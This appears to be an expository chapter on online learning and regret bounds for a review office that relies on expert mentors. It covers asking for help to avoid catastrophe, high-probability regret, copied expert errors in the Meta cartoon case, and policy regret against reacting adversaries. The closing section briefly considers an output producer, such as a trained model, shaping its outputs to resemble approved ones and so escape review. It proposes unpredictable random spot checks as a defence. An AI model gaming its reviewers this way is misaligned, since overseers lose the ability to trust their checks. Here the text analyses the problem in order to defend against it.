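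*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum of losses with a product of payoffs, where each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner tries to maximise the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. A learner with a 99.9 percent chance in each round has a high average payoff, but only about a 0.005 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 rounds.

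The learner can ask a mentor for help. In general, any algorithm must either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough that a learner could master it when nothing was at stake, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks can tend to zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to situations that never repeat exactly and actions with lasting effects. The agent mostly relies on an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks the mentor when a situation is unlike any it has seen. The mentor shows the right action before the agent acts, so the agent never has to discover a disastrous action by trying it.

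The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. When a situation takes n numbers to describe, the regret bound over T rounds grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With ten numbers, a million rounds reduce the bound on average regret per round only to about half its starting value, ignoring constants. The agent also has to recognise which situations are alike, so it inherits the weaknesses of whatever similarity measure it uses.

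An office can handle some grave errors more simply by having an expert read every letter that could stop a payment before the letter is sent. For AI agents, Buhl and colleagues suggest evaluating several candidate actions before the agent carries one out, but it is not yet known how well this would work.

### Unlucky runs

Most of the bounds so far limit expected regret, an average over the learner's random draws, but an office runs its program only once. An expected regret of 2,240 could mean a regret of 240 in 99 runs out of 100 and about 200,000 in the remaining one.

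Luo, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Improved High-Probability Regret for Adversarial Bandits with Time-Varying Feedback Graphs*, warn that standard algorithms with near-optimal expected regret can suffer regret proportional to T with a probability that does not shrink as T grows. For the average to stay low, the other runs must on average beat the best single action. The large regret occurs because the algorithms divide observed losses by small probabilities, so one unlucky observation can make the learner avoid a good action for a long time.

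Exp3-IX reduces this risk through implicit exploration, but an earlier high-probability bound for it contained an extra term of order K. The term hardly matters when there are 40 answers to choose from, but it makes the bound useless when there are $10^{16}$ policies, each of which chooses an answer for each of ten types of request. Luo and colleagues replace K with the independence number α, up to logarithmic factors.

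They also cover actions without self-loops. When the learner plays such an action more than half the time, their algorithm overestimates its loss so that the learner keeps trying other actions, which is the only way to detect whether that action has become worse. For weakly observable graphs, they combine Exp3-IX's estimates with exploration of a covering set.

The extra certainty multiplies the main term by a fairly small factor. For a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, that factor is about 2.6 for strongly observable graphs and 1.9 for weakly observable ones. Without constants and other logarithms, scheme A's rate rises from 2,240 to about 5,900 and scheme B's from 17,100 to about 32,600.

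### When the expert is wrong

When one expert verdict is applied to many outputs, any mistake in it is copied to all of them. Suppose experts get 2 percent of verdicts wrong, independently of each other. If they review 8,000 outputs one by one, about 160 verdicts will be wrong, and the number will rarely fall outside 135 to 185. If they review one output from each of ten groups of 800 and copy the verdict to the rest of the group, the average is still 160, but there is an 82 percent chance of no errors and an 18 percent chance of at least 800.

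*Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, describes a real example. Meta keeps a bank of images that break its rules and automatically removes posts that match them. Meta wrongly added a cartoon of police violence to the bank, which led to mass removals. Although 215 users appealed and 98 percent of the appeals succeeded, the image stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board.

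The appeals corrected individual posts but not the stored verdict that caused the removals. The Oversight Board called on Meta to remove wrongly banked images from the bank quickly. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes work on tools that flag banked images for another review and use appeals to trace the causes of wrong removals. A review office can do the same by recording which review each copied verdict came from and, when someone successfully challenges one copy, reopening all the verdicts copied from the same review.

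Large groups also justify a second expert review before the office copies a verdict. If a wrong verdict does as much harm as a wrong answer, a review costs 0.25, and the second expert catches the first one's mistakes, then a second review is worthwhile in groups of more than about 12 outputs. It helps less if the experts share a misconception. In a learning algorithm, by contrast, a single mistaken grade does little lasting damage because later grades outweigh it.

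### Losses that react to the learner

Most of the theory assumes that the adversary fixes the losses in advance. In practice, what an office sends today can affect what it receives tomorrow. Suppose short letters confuse claimants, who write back with muddled questions that no kind of answer handles well. An office that sends only short letters then has high losses, but its regret is close to zero because every other kind of answer to the same questions would also have had high losses. If the office had sent full answers from the start, the questions would have stayed clear and the losses low.

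Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a different measure for such cases. *Policy regret* compares the learner with the losses that would have occurred if it had played another action all along. If $\ell_t$ can depend on all the choices so far,

$$\text{policy regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(I_1,\dots,I_t)\right] - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i,\dots,i).$$

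The two measures agree when the losses are fixed in advance, but otherwise they can differ greatly. Plaut and colleagues describe an agent whose first action traps it in a bad state forever. If regret compares actions only in the states the agent reaches, the agent counts as a success, because no later action makes a difference. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation for ordinary regret when the adversary reacts.

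No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every way an adversary might react to its choices. With 40 possible answers, at least one has a probability of 1/40 or more of being sent first. The adversary can set all later losses to 1 if the learner sends that answer first, and to 0 otherwise. Over a million requests, the learner then loses at least about 25,000 on average, while always sending a different answer would have lost nothing. The learner's ordinary regret is still zero, because that measure keeps the losses fixed as they occurred, and they were the same for every answer.

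The learner can do better if reactions fade, so that each loss depends only on the current choice and the previous m choices. It can keep each answer for a block of B requests and ignore the first m losses, which the previous answer still affects. Over the rest of the block, it sees how the answer performs when the office sends it consistently. Learning in blocks adds about $\sqrt{KTB}$ to the regret, and the ignored requests add about $Tm/B$. With 40 answers and effects that last for 100 requests, the best block is about 630 requests long. The rate is then about 159,000 over a million requests, compared with 6,300 for ordinary regret.

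The problem remains even if experts review every output. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) proves that an adversary with limited memory can force policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ even when the learner sees every loss. Links may also reveal less than they appear to. Arora and colleagues derive a policy regret bound for feedback graphs by assuming that a link reveals what another action would have lost if the learner had been repeating it. But an expert who scores an unsent letter can't observe how claimants would have reacted to weeks of such letters.

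A penalty for changing the answer is the simplest reactive loss because it depends only on the previous choice. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) determines the rate for bandit feedback with this penalty, up to a constant factor. The rate is $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(\ln(2+T/K))^{2/3}$, where the divisor is about 4.7 for 40 answers and a million requests. Holding one answer throughout each block is therefore not quite optimal. Gan's algorithm changes answers at random moments within a block and gives most weight to the losses just before and after a change. Comparing these losses cancels much of the variation the two answers share.

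### When outputs adapt to reviews

A model that trains on review outcomes also produces reactive losses, since each grade can change all its later outputs. This effect may not fade, because every new version starts from the previous one. If it doesn't fade, the bounds for limited memory don't apply. Christiano's argument avoids this by including all future effects in $U_t$, but an expert's grade usually reflects only the output being graded.

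The office can limit the problem by freezing the model between updates and reviewing a new random sample after each update. While the model is frozen, the ordinary bounds apply to the office's choices, as long as claimants don't react to the letters.

The links may fail sooner than the average grade suggests. If the producer of the outputs gains by making them resemble approved ones, similarity is no longer evidence that they deserve the same verdict. The office can detect this by continuing to review random outputs inside groups it already trusts, for example by repeating the test with random pairs, as long as the producer can't predict which outputs the experts will read. Even then, the reviews reveal only faults that the experts can recognise.
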